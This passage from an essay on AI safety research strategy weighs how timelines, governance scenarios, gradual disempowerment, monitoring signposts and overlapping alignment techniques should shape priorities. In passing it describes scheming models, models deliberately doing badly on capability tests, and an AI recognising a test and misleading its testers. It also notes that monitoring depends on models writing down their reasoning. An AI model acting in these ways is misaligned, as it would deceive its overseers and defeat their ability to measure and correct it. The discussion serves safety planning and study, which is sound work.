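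Experienced researchers may well be able to do that, since nobody would have time to train replacements for them. Funders probably can't, because large sums take years to spend well. These estimates are rough, and MacAskill and Taylor differ almost fivefold on how much of the future's potential people would achieve in the 2027 case. But the choice depends only on the ratio between the two cases, and both rate the 2035 case higher, by 54% and 29%.

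High risk also doesn't always mean high leverage. In Wentworth's picture, people have to survive two stages in a row, whereas only one of the short and long timelines will happen. If a project adds a small fixed amount to the log-odds of survival, and $s$ is the chance of survival in a given future, the project raises that chance in proportion to $s(1-s)$, which is greatest when $s$ is 50%. The project therefore has about five times as much leverage in a future with a 50% risk as in one with a 95% risk. So people who think short timelines are almost hopeless have a reason to work on longer ones, and the argument for betting on early arrival works best for those who are only moderately pessimistic.

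Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, worries that people already trying to make AI go well may be planning too heavily around an early arrival. His example is a book, which takes about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to matter. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. With the commenter's estimate of 50%, it would keep half, if we treat the two milestones as the same. This large disagreement about timelines changes the book's value by a factor of only 1.6. As Ord points out, a person's best option is often several times better than their next best, so a slow project can remain the right choice.

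### Sorting questions by scenario

A team at MIRI avoided choosing one future to plan for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sorts about 400 research questions under four scenarios, mostly according to how governments respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch continues the present limited regulation of private companies. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. The team judged how dangerous each would be:

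| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Someone who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does would lower the ratings for loss of control, and the national project would then look much less reckless.

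This sorting separates questions that matter in only one scenario from those that matter in several. For instance, threats of sabotage keep the peace only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt. Whether that is possible matters little in the other scenarios. Forecasting what models will be able to do is useful in nearly all of them, so a researcher who is unsure which scenario to expect could reasonably start there.

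The list has no probabilities, so it can't be used to rank the questions. The team favours a halt because it would be safest, whether or not it is likely. This makes sense because governments can choose a halt, and research can make that choice easier. The simple rule leaves this out because it treats the probabilities as fixed. If the chance of survival is 80% with a halt and 40% without one, work that raises the probability of a halt by one percentage point adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, even if a halt remains unlikely.

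### Work that helps in one future and harms in another

A project can also make things worse. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "alignment" for several aims that sometimes conflict. One of their examples is hallucination, when language models make things up. People worried about misinformation will want models to do this less, but those worried about an AI takeover may object to reducing it without other safeguards, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could scheme more effectively or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

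Suppose reducing hallucination is worth 3 units if the main danger is incompetent AI and −5 if it is scheming AI. The work is then worth doing only if the chance that scheming is the main danger is below 37.5%. Someone who had considered only incompetent AI would value the work at 3 units and miss this condition.

Some work avoids the conflict. Jha and colleagues suggest that filtering training data and having outsiders test models could be useful under several threat models. They argue that the trade-offs exist but haven't measured them. They do propose experiments, such as testing how much reducing hallucination improves the abilities a scheming model would need, which researchers could do with current models. Companies would probably reduce hallucination anyway, so one researcher's decision to help or abstain may make little difference.

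### A future without a takeover

Most work on catastrophic AI risk assumes either that people misuse AI or that AI turns on people abruptly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which neither happens and people still lose control of their civilisation. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A person can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of others earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money too. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century.

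If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, most of the income people earn from that work will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, which can then spend their profits on influencing politics and culture. People might grow richer for a while even as their share of economic power shrinks. Eventually they might be unable to afford land or energy because AI systems can use them more profitably.

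Because none of this requires an AI to disobey anyone, the four agendas would do little to prevent it. They might even speed it up, since a company that can trust its AI will hand over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call instead for ways to measure how much influence people still have, attempts to protect that influence, and research on how large numbers of AI systems and institutions behave together.

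The probability of this future is hard to judge. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who were losing their incomes might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another and make resistance difficult, which explains how resistance could fail but not how likely it is to fail. Even if the probability is fairly modest, this future could deserve more work because so few people are preparing for it. The same goes for AI that keeps learning while people use it, a risk that DeepMind's plan leaves for later.

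### Signposts

Priorities based on probabilities go out of date as evidence arrives. Assumption-based planning, the RAND method behind the negation test, deals with this in its later steps. As Dewar and colleagues describe it, planners first find the assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. They then define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They also look for shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold or to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

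Much of the monitoring of today's AI depends on the assumption that models write down the reasoning that matters. If a model solved more than a chosen share of difficult problems without writing any reasoning, that could be a signpost that this assumption is failing. Developers could help keep the assumption true by avoiding designs in which models reason in a form nobody can read. As a hedge, interpretability researchers could improve their methods of reading a model's activations before anyone depends on those methods.

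Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, then planning as though that world were certain. This is close to nearcasting, except that planners choose the world that would cause their plan the most trouble.

They also warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. The Army had human enemies in mind, but an AI that recognises a test could also mislead its testers. Signposts that show danger are therefore more trustworthy than those that show safety, because a model that breaks into a hardened network must have that ability, while one that fails may be pretending.

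A signpost must also appear early enough for researchers to act on it. If a research team needs a year to change direction and a signpost gives six months' warning, the team has to start hedging before the signpost appears.

*Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* proposes a system that would have people act while they can still measure the danger. In its green zone, the risk of a takeover is low and the measurements are reliable. In its orange zone, both are still true, but conditions have drifted far enough that people have to respond. EleutherAI, a research group, has built a model that could help people choose what to measure. It represents the future as a race between cooperative and uncooperative AI workers, with human workers mattering less over time, and is meant to show which unknown quantities affect the outcome most.

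### Skill, tractability and shared errors

Differences in skill can easily outweigh differences in how likely each future is. A mathematician who is five times as productive in agent foundations as in machine learning should stay in agent foundations even if the future in which theory matters is only a third as likely as the one in which machine learning work does, other things being equal. Newcomers have less experience to lose by switching, which is another reason to expect stated assumptions to matter most to them.

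Tractability is harder to account for because nobody knows how much a year of work on any agenda reduces the risk. In the two-stage example, a tenfold error in tractability would cancel the advantage of working on the later stage, and estimates in this field could easily be wrong by that much. Researchers also tend to be optimistic about the problems they chose. The rule is more reliable for showing how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a decision than for ranking agendas.

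Extra safeguards also add little protection if they fail in the same conditions as the existing ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. The three that fit most easily into current practice train a model on feedback from people, other AI or a weaker supervisor, and they shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate and direct changes to a model's internal representations had largely different weaknesses, so the two together might guard against most of the seven conditions if developers can combine them. Dung and Mai stress that this verdict is tentative, and their case for debate relies partly on theorems that assume ideal players.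 Six of the seven techniques depended on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

Scalable oversight, control and audits of a model's internals would all lose much of their value if capabilities jumped suddenly, so dividing researchers among the three offers less protection than it appears to. Theory about agents and preparations for a halt depend much less on gradual progress, which is a reason to fund some of both even if a sudden jump seems unlikely.
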